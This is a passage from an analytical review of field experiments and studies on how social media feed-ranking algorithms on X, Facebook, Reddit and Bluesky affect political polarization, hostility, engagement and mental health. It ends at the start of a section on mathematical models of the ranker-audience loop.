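News outlets also made up less of the ranked feed in data from later in 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, captured the first 100 posts in the chronological and ranked feeds of several hundred American users. News outlets wrote 26.7% of the chronological posts and 11.3% of the ranked ones, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Ranking therefore favoured conservative content relative to the chronological feed, but these users, who were more often Democrats than Republicans, still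 saw almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

### Replies and users' own values

Unlike a chronological feed, X's ranked feed reorders posts from accounts people follow and adds posts from accounts they don't. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, isolated how the ranker selects posts from followed accounts. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American X users, selected to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

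The researchers asked participants how much they cared about 19 basic values from a standard theory in psychology, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of reaching the ranked "For You" feed, and compared the resulting ranking of values with each participant's own.

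They made the comparison with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Suppose a person ranks four values in the order caring, freedom, security, tradition, while the ranker favours them in the order tradition, freedom, security, caring. Caring and tradition each differ by three places, and the other two match. With d as the difference in places and n as the number of values, the correlation is

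1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 18 / 60 = −0.8.

People in the study tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their values (average correlation 0.30), but the ranker tended to amplify values that did not match theirs (−0.15). It favoured posts about obeying rules, security and tradition over posts about caring and concern for others. The correlation between people's values and the amplified values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence for a difference between the parties is therefore stronger than the evidence that the feed conflicts with Republicans' values.

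Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people did during the next 24 hours. The table shows how closely people's own values matched those in the posts they acted on.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies were less selective, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but X's ranker gave them a large weight. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a conservative post, the ranker counts the reply as a sign of interest and shows more such posts, and the Democrat argues again.

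The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the mechanism causally. The difference between the parties may also have a simpler cause. If the ranker places posts expressing tradition above posts expressing care for everyone, its choices will suit Republicans better regardless of whether Democrats reply. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. Researchers could test the mechanism by switching off the reply term for randomly chosen users and measuring whether their feeds matched their values better.

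Press accounts have overstated the study's result. Its table shows that people liked and reposted agreeable posts more than posts they disagreed with, and likes and reposts made up most of the recorded actions. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) instead reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with. 404 Media's word "ragebait" also goes beyond what the researchers coded, because they measured values rather than outrage. A post praising tradition may conflict with a reader's values without attacking anyone.

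Other evidence does connect the ranked feed with hostile content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that X's ranked feed contained 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarizing content than its chronological feed. Toxic content increased by 80% for left-leaning users but did not change significantly for right-leaning users. Right-leaning content increased by more than 20% for both groups. These results fit a feedback loop driven by angry replies, but they would also fit a ranker that promoted hostile right-wing posts to everyone, if right-leaning users' chronological feeds already contained many of them.

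Partisan skews appear on TikTok as well as X. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found them in 323 experiments with "sock puppets", accounts that researchers control. With these accounts, researchers can hold behaviour constant but cannot see how real people's habits shape a feed.

The Stanford team has built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the values its user chooses. Epstein warns that this could produce feeds that only echo people's tastes, a result much like the one-sided improvement in the simulation by Milli and colleagues.

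### Switching the ranker off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, Meta and outside academics collaborated on the largest early experiments on whether feeds change people. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and left the others on the usual ranked one. The chronological group spent substantially less time on the platforms and was less active.

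Their feeds also changed, with more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Over three months, however, there was no detectable change in affective polarization, issue polarization, or political knowledge.

In a companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uivil language, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes they had specified in advance, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. A third experiment, which removed reshared posts,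 also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

The chronological feed was a poor trade-off for a company because it greatly reduced use without measurably reducing polarization. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, which introduces an interview with Guess, concludes more broadly that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization." That conclusion assumes that removing a ranker would undo any effects it had already had.

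### Switching the ranker on and off on X

Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption without the platform's help. X let users choose between the ranked and chronological feeds, so in July 2023 the researchers paid members of YouGov's survey panel to use one or the other, assigned at random. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

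The study contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among the other 3,759, they compared those who left the ranked feed with those who kept it. The table gives effects in standard deviations. Bold effects differ from zero at the 5% level. For political attitudes, positive numbers mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

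| Outcome | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| All policy and news attitudes | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Opposition to investigating Trump | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

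The engagement measure combines people's own answers about how they used X. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching also affected political views. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed.

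An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is large for a change in ranking. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues described put the usual effect on broad attitudes below 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, though, so the true effect could be close to the usual size. The researchers combined all the policy and news questions into one index, so it is unlikely that they found an effect only because they tested many outcomes.

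The switching-off comparison had three times as many people as the switching-on comparison, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. The estimated effect was +0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been about −0.12, far outside that interval.

Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the ranker moved the parties' supporters further apart on these issues (ideological divergence) without making them dislike each other more (affective polarization).

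### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the ranker changed whom people followed. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account after the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists. People who switched the ranker off did not unfollow these accounts, so they kept seeing their posts in the chronological feed.

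Suppose a person's chronological feed contains 10 activist posts out of every 100, and the ranked feed raises this to 20. The person follows some of the new activists, so when they return to the chronological feed, the number falls only to 16. An experiment that switches the ranker off measures the effect of removing 4 posts, although the ranker added 10.

The researchers checked for this carry-over in the chronological feeds. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people assigned to the ranker than in those of people who had stayed off it. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. This is good evidence that the ranker influences a feed that supposedly reflects users' own choices, so studies that use a chronological feed as a neutral baseline, including the one by Milli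 and colleagues, may underestimate the ranker's total effect.

The explanation rests on a small difference. The study compared the followed accounts of 556 people who had started on the chronological feed, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. Yet the change in political attitudes appears across the whole group. New follows probably explain part of the change, and posts that people saw without following anyone explain the rest.

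People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently. They were slightly older and more often college graduates, and they used X more for news. The results held when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other, but reweighting cannot remove differences in unmeasured traits. For example, people who avoid the ranked feed may want more control over what they read. To rule this out, researchers could randomly assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed, then later switch half of each group.

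The carry-over might explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in opinions when they switched the ranker off in 2020. But it fits X better than Facebook, because X's ranked feed introduces people to many strangers, while Facebook's drew mainly on friends, groups and pages that people had already chosen. The carry-over also isn't needed to explain a lack of change in affective polarization, since that did not change on X even when people switched the ranker on.

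Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the same explanation, because leaving also removes posts from followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, quitting Facebook and Instagram reduced people's reported support for Trump, but the effect didn't meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Quitting also removes everything else on the platform, including advertisements and arguments with relatives, so these results can't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

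### Disputes over the Meta experiments

Meta's involvement raised doubts about how independent the 2020 research was. Michael Wagner, who observed the project for several years, discussed its independence in a *Science* commentary, *Independence by permission* (2023). He considered the studies trustworthy but argued that the arrangement should not be a model for others, because the academics' independence depended on Meta's permission.

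Working with Meta let the researchers use the platforms' own records of use and run experiments with tens of thousands of people. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and their smaller sample made it hard to compare groups. Their experiment, run independently of Meta, also found that switching a ranker off did not change political attitudes, so Meta's influence alone probably did not produce the earlier result.

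Another criticism, made by Bagchi and colleagues (2024) in a letter to *Science*, is that Facebook's temporary measures to limit misinformation around the 2020 election had reduced misinformation in the control group's ranked feed. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranker shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

This limits the result to an unusual few months when the ranked feed may have been milder than normal, though the random comparison is still valid because both groups used Facebook during the same period. The same problem could affect any study on a live platform, including the one on X, because a company can change its ranker during the study without telling anyone.

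Milli and colleagues note that the experiments could not measure how a ranker changes what politicians and publishers post, because both groups' feeds drew on the same pool of posts.

The 2020 results are stronger evidence about remedies for polarization than about its causes. Garcia (2023) concludes in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that they show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization. That holds for the changes Meta tested, at least over three months. But the results don't show that people would be equally polarized if Facebook had never ranked its feed for engagement.

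### Hostile posts and lasting hostility

Twitter's ranked feed in February 2023 made people feel worse about the other side immediately after reading. Seven weeks of the same kind of feed on X that summer left affective polarization unchanged. These results can both be true because participants in the first study reacted to individual tweets, while those in the second rated the parties in general, an attitude most of them had held for years. Irritation from reading a tweet may also fade before the next survey.

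The chronological feed is also a poor test of what happens when people see less hostility. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, which could have had opposite effects. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how many hostile posts people saw and found a shift of about two points in warmth towards the other party. An effect this small could disappear in an experiment that also changes the rest of the feed.

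In the experiment on X, the estimated effect of switching the ranker on has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations for partisanship and affective polarization. The redesigned feeds that Stray and colleagues tested reduced affective polarization by 0.027 on a different index. An experiment of this size would probably have missed a similar increase from X's ranker, even though an effect that small would be worth knowing about.

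## Field experiments with redesigned feeds

Researchers can leave a platform's ranker running and alter its output before it reaches the screen, instead of replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. They have done this with browser extensions on X, Facebook and Reddit. On Bluesky, a smaller network that allows custom feeds, one team built its own ranker.

### How a browser extension changes a feed

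When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's servers and receives a batch of 35, five of them advertisements. The extension that Piccardi and colleagues wrote intercepts this batch, sends the posts to the researchers' server, and passes the rearranged batch on to the page. The page displays the posts as if X had sent them in that order.

The server scores each political post with the eight-factor measure of antidemocratic and hostile content. If GPT-3.5 takes more than eight seconds to rate a factor, the server counts that factor as absent, so slow responses leave some hostile posts where they were. Scoring adds about three seconds when the feed first opens. The control groups had the same delay, so it can't explain any difference between the groups.

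A post with at least four of the eight factors moves down by

position × score × 10 places.

A post in third place with a score of 5 therefore drops 150 places. The median participant saw 94 posts a day, so most people would never reach it, though it stays in the feed for anyone who keeps scrolling.

An extension can rearrange only the posts that the platform sends, so Piccardi and colleagues borrowed hostile posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning to show people more hostility than X had sent them. They chose these posts at random from the 100 highest-scoring ones of the previous 24 hours and inserted them at random positions.

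### Less or more hostility on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. All feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days to provide a baseline. For the next seven days, treated participants saw fewer hostile posts in one experiment and more in the other. The table shows the effects relative to the control groups, with 95% intervals for warmth.

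| | Less hostility | More hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts moved per person per day | 85.4 down | 10.9 up |
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

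Both intervals for warmth come close to zero, so neither experiment would be convincing by itself. Together they are more convincing, because different people took part in each and the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If we assume the two effects are equal in size, a weighted average gives a shift of about 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.8.

Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. The added posts were among the most hostile available, while many of the demoted posts had barely met the threshold for hostility. A few extreme posts may therefore matter more than many mildly hostile ones. If so, a platform could get much of the benefit by demoting only the worst posts, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

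The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in surveys placed in the feed. When the researchers asked participants afterwards how often they had felt these emotions while reading social media, there was no significant difference between the treated and control groups. People also rarely noticed the intervention. About 74% said the extension had not affected their experience, with little difference between the groups, so they probably did not guess the purpose and give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

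### What happened to engagement on X

The preprint reports engagement in detail. The percentages in the table are shares of the posts that stayed on screen for at least a second.

| Measure | Control | Less hostility | Control | More hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | 46.8 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| Posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |
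| Posts reshared | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, nor are those in the number of posts and replies people wrote. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement is probably small, but their intervals include effects that a company would consider large. After adjustment for people's behaviour in the first three days, less hostility changed the share of posts liked by −0.29 percentage points, with an interval from −1.0 to +0.4. The lower end would be a loss of about a fifth of likes per post viewed. The interval for daily sessions includes a loss of about 8%.

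The likes that people gave before the experiment suggest a much smaller loss. They liked 4.6% of hostile posts, 5.23% of other political posts and 4.29% of non-political posts. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of the feed, so the intervention removed about 9.7% of what people would otherwise have seen. If non-political posts took all of those places, and people liked each kind of post as often as before, the overall rate would fall by

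0.097 × (4.6 − 4.29) = 0.03 percentage points,

or less than 1% of all likes. If other political posts took the places instead, the rate would rise. An experiment with 1,256 people could not detect changes this small.

The results for time spent on X are harder to interpret. People who saw fewer hostile posts spent about 10% less time there, but people who saw more of them also spent 7% less. If hostility held people's attention, the second group should have spent more time on X. Both differences may be due to chance, or the inserted posts may have been a poor match for people's interests.

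The study was published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that participants with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The finding on likes can be consistent with the preprint, which tested the share of posts that people liked, because the data released with the article also include the number of likes. Someone who reads fewer posts will give fewer likes even if the share stays the same. The preprint had also estimated a loss of time on X, but that loss could have been due to chance. The published result is therefore a reason to expect that demoting hostile posts on X would reduce engagement somewhat, and it weakens the preprint's suggestion that platforms could demote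 them with little loss of engagement.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The experiment on X tested a single change for a week. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues ran from September 2024 to February 2025, tested five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X. The organisers chose two themselves and picked the other three through a competition among researchers. Their extension took the top 30 to 50 items from each platform and could reorder, delete or add posts. The last column shows the change in their index of affective polarization, in standard deviations.

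| Ranker | People | Change to the feed | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | Moves up posts and comments with bridging attributes, such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | Also moves down insults, identity attacks, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals side with typically conservative views, or the reverse | Not significant |
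| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | 1,444 | Inserts news that matches the person's interests, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Another 2,729 people kept their usual feeds. These group sizes add up to 9,709, slightly more than the sample of 9,386 people that Stray and colleagues report.

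The estimates for all five rankers point towards less polarization. Only two were significant, but the other three rankers may also work, because the experiment was too small to show that any ranker worked better than another. The reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 thermometer points, comes from pooling the results for all five, as Stray and colleagues had planned from the start.

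This reduction is relative to the control group, because the researchers compared how much each group changed between surveys. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an election campaign widens the gap between people's ratings of the two parties from 40 to 42 points in the control group, but only from 40 to 40.5 in the treated group. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 points, even though the gap widened in both groups.

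The two rankers based on bridging attributes differ only in how they treat negative content. The simpler one orders posts by their average score on the bridging attributes, while the other subtracts their average score on the negative attributes from that. A moving personal story that ends by insulting Republicans might score 0.6 for bridging and 0.5 for negative content, and a plain question about a new law might score 0.4 and 0.1. The simpler ranker puts the story first (0.6 against 0.4), and the other puts the question first (0.3 against 0.1). Subtracting negative content may therefore matter, but the difference between the two rankers' effects on polarization could be due to chance.

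The result for Add News agrees with an earlier experiment. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side, and the gap between their ratings of the parties fell by about one point. In the Ranking Challenge, however, people who saw the added news did no better on questions about current events, so learning from the news may not be what made them less hostile. They may instead have become less hostile because the news pushed down other posts, some of which would have been hostile. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding posts about sport or cooking, instead of news, to another group's feeds.

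### Ten outcomes and the people who stayed

Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes. Three changed significantly: polarization, people's reported experience of the platforms, and active time. Mental health, news knowledge, empathy across party lines, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about other people's support for it did not change significantly. General trust in people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

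If the rankers had no effects and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold, but only about a 1% chance that three would. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all three results. The polarization result is the least secure, because it passed only the 5% threshold, while the worse experience and the extra time on X passed the 1% threshold. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also reports no significant changes in answers to the weekly questions in people's feeds, whereas in-feed questions showed the largest effects in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. The best reason to believe the polarization result is that it is close in size to the results of Levy and of Piccardi and colleagues.

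Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the rankers affected whether people dropped out, so the comparison between the groups should be sound. But the results describe people who were willing to keep a research extension on their computers for months. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all used social media on a desktop computer, which is no longer how most people use it.

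Jigsaw paid for part of the work on the two rankers that use its classifiers. The registered plan limits how much this funding could have influenced the main result, but a replication by a team without such funding would be useful.

### "Without sacrificing engagement"

The full title of the paper claims that the rankers reduced polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". On Facebook and Reddit, active time fell by 0.37 and 0.20 minutes a day, so for those platforms the claim is wrong, though the losses were small. On X, active time rose by 0.32 minutes. If the three averages cover the same participants, total time fell by

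0.37 + 0.20 − 0.32 = 0.25 minutes,

or 15 seconds a day. A person would hardly notice this, but a company might. Meta earns about $59 billion a quarter from advertising on its apps, so if revenue fell in proportion to use, a loss of 1% would cost it roughly $590 million every three months.

Stray and colleagues conclude that we "cannot assume that every platform is on the Pareto frontier" between what is good for society and what is good for business. On this view, X was not on the frontier, since a different ranker lowered polarization and raised use. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because every treated participant had all three feeds changed at once, so the effect on polarization can't be separated by platform. The fall in polarization could have come entirely from Facebook, where people spent less time. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues makes it plausible that the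 changes on X contributed, but time on X did not rise in that experiment.

Because all the feeds changed together, someone who grew bored with the new Facebook feed may have opened X instead. The extra time on X would then be weak evidence about the effect of its new ranker. The organisers write that they do not know why time rose on X and fell elsewhere. A group in which only X's feed changed would have shown whether people were moving between platforms.

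The rankers also differed in their effects on use. Diverse Approval significantly reduced time on X but had no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit, while the other four rankers had positive estimated effects on X and negative ones on Facebook and Reddit. Diverse Approval might therefore suit Facebook, where it did not measurably reduce use, but its own effect on polarization was not statistically significant.

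The index of people's experience on the platforms also fell, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both show people posts from accounts they don't follow, which may displace posts they value, and news about politics can be depressing. The organisers point out that they did not improve the rankers through repeated user testing, as a company would have. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did not significantly worsen the index, although it reduced polarization about as much as Add News. Of the five rankers, it is the best candidate for one that a platform could adopt with few drawbacks, but it still seems to have reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit.

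The phrase "without a large loss of engagement" would describe these results better. They do show that outside researchers, without access to a platform's full supply of posts, can design rankers that reduce hostility a little while changing use by only seconds a day. A company might reduce the loss further, because it could choose from thousands of posts for each person and keep using its own predictions of what that person likes.

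### Limiting extreme users on Bluesky

On Bluesky, researchers could also build the engagement-based feed used for comparison. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the small number of very active and extreme users who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts.

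The engagement-based feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the higher figure may apply mainly to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political. If the chronological feed had the same share, a 57.3% increase would make almost 40% of the engagement-based feed political.

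People with the engagement-based feed came to believe that users in their network were more hostile to the other party. They also overestimated how much others disapproved of toxic posts. This overestimate was unexpected, and Brady suggests that people see toxic posts attract angry replies and infer that the network rejects them. Both findings concern beliefs about other people, so they do not show that participants themselves became more hostile.

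The redesigned feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one. Kellogg Insight describes the redesign as reducing the reach of extreme accounts without judging the content of posts. According to Northwestern University, it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, the feed was partly designed to produce this result, which makes the finding less impressive. One of the journal's reviewers raised this objection to the original plan, writing that such an outcome "sounds almost like a manipulation check", meaning a test of whether the feed worked as designed.

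After the election, people with the redesigned feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed. Brady takes this as evidence that the trade-off between healthy discussion and engagement is not inevitable. The result is good evidence about stated satisfaction, which is different from time spent on the platform or retention.

A bigger difficulty is that the engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, compared with either of the other feeds. If it did not raise these kinds of engagement, replacing it would be unlikely to lower them. The Bluesky feed may have been a weaker ranker than those on Facebook and Instagram, which the companies had refined for years. On those platforms, switching to a chronological feed substantially reduced use. To test the trade-off, researchers would need to start with an engagement-based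 feed that clearly keeps people on the platform longer than a chronological one, then measure how much of that extra time remains with the redesigned feed.

Paying participants also makes their activity harder to interpret. Under the original plan, people had to log in at least twice a day and post, like or share something at least once. A reviewer pointed out that they could like the first post they saw and log off. The researchers revised the design after these reviews, but people paid to take part in any study have a reason to keep using a feed they would otherwise abandon.

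The reviewers also doubted that the planned sample of 1,600 people, which could detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, was large enough to detect changes in hostility. The final sample was only a quarter larger, and the effect that Stray and colleagues later found was 0.027. The Bluesky experiment is therefore much better evidence of what different rankers show people than of how those people feel towards the other party.

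### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Mateusz Stalinski and two other researchers hid toxic posts from people's feeds entirely instead of moving them down, and people spent less time on their feeds as a result. This is the clearest experimental evidence that removing rude and aggressive content can reduce engagement on a platform. Toxicity and political hostility overlap only in part, so removing polite attacks on the other party might affect engagement differently.

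In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested whether people felt better when their feeds were less toxic. They followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, in one wave during the 2024 election campaign and another outside it. For treated participants, a browser extension hid every post and comment that scored above 0.33 on Perspective's toxicity scale, without leaving a visible gap. For some control participants, it hid a matching share of posts at random.

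The treated participants' combined symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control participants. On the standard questionnaires, this was an increase of 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12.1 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so a disrupted feed does not explain the result. Symptoms were still higher in a follow-up survey after twelve weeks.

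Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think people lost contact with those around them. A rude post by a friend still tells the reader what the friend cares about and is arguing over. Of the possible explanations they measured, loneliness showed the largest effect, rising by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from large accounts. It was also greater for heavy users of Facebook (0.17) and X (0.21) than for heavy users of Reddit (0.01), where people gather around topics. Most of the hidden political posts whose side the researchers could identify came from the reader's own side.

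This explanation is reasonable, but 664 people is a small sample for comparing subgroups, and the main effect could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. Other experiments also give reasons for caution. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in mental health in a much larger sample, and two of their rankers never removed a post. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry and sad while scrolling through a less hostile feed. These results are compatible if demoting posts preserves enough contact with friends and hiding them does not, or if a calmer feed is pleasant in the moment but lonelier over six weeks. An experiment that randomly assigned people to have the same posts hidden, demoted or labeled with a warning would show which explanation is right.

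Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labels as an alternative, so readers can decide whether to open a toxic post. They also propose moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. The feed on Bluesky came close to the second proposal by limiting a small number of prominent users, and people enjoyed it more.

### From an experiment to a whole platform

The table compares the four designs.

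| Experiment | People and length | Change to the feed | Effect on people | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X, 10 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | About 2 points warmer or colder towards the other party | Not significant in the preprint; less time and fewer likes with less hostility in the published version |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X, up to 6 months | Five rankers | Gap between the parties down 1.5 points; experience slightly worse | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |
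| Brady and colleagues | 2,000 on Bluesky, 8 weeks | Engagement-based, chronological or less extreme | More enjoyment with the less extreme feed after the election | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 664 on Facebook, Reddit and X, 6 weeks | Toxic posts hidden | More anxiety and depression | Less time in an earlier experiment |

None of these experiments changed the feeds of everyone a participant knew. If a whole platform adopted a ranker, people who became less hostile might also share fewer hostile posts, so their friends would see fewer of them. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the ranker's effect larger. An experiment on scattered users can't measure this added effect or the response of creators.

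Phones are another reason the effects might be larger. The extensions work only in browsers, and Martin Saveski, one of the researchers behind the X experiment, told Scientific American in *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that a version for apps would be technically harder. If a participant does a third of their scrolling on a computer and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, a ranker that also covered the phone would reduce the gap between the parties by 4.5 points instead of 1.5, but the loss of time spent on Facebook would rise from 0.37 to 1.1 minutes a day. Phones can also distort the measured loss, since someone who dislikes the altered feed can open the app and get the old one. The extension would then record less use although the platform had lost nothing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues looked for such a shift towards phones and did not find one.

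A platform that adopts a redesigned feed could lose more engagement to competitors than the experiments suggest. Participants in the Ranking Challenge who disliked the new feed on one platform found the same ranker on the other two. If Facebook alone changed its ranker, dissatisfied users could move to a rival that still ranked for engagement. An outside team could estimate this effect by changing the feed on one platform and recording time spent on all three.

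Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who did not work on the ten-day experiment on X, told Scientific American that its effects might fade or build up over time. Platforms also differ and keep changing. In a commentary that Beckwith quotes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok", and that findings about Twitter from four years earlier may no longer apply to X.

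Some members of the Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose bridging feeds, on phones as well as computers. The project will show whether people keep such a feed without being paid. It will provide less evidence about the effect on polarization, because people who choose a bridging feed probably differ from those who don't. A platform could measure that effect by dividing its users into communities that mostly follow one another and giving the new ranker to a random half of the communities. Friends and many creators would then have the same ranker, and the company could compare hostility and retention between the two halves after a year.

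## Mathematical models of the loop between ranker and audience

Researchers use mathematical models to study how a ranker and its whole audience affect each other over years, which the field experiments were too short to show. In this loop, the ranker shows a post, the post shifts the reader's opinion a little, and the ranker chooses the next post to suit the new opinion. Researchers can simulate the loop for any length of time, but the results depend on the model's assumptions about people.

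### Three steps of the loop

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use a very simple rule. A reader's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and so does the stance r of each post. After each post,

new x = (1 − α) × x + α × r,

where α is the influence of one post. The ranker shows r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. To add diversity, it sometimes shows a post with a random stance instead, with probability ε.

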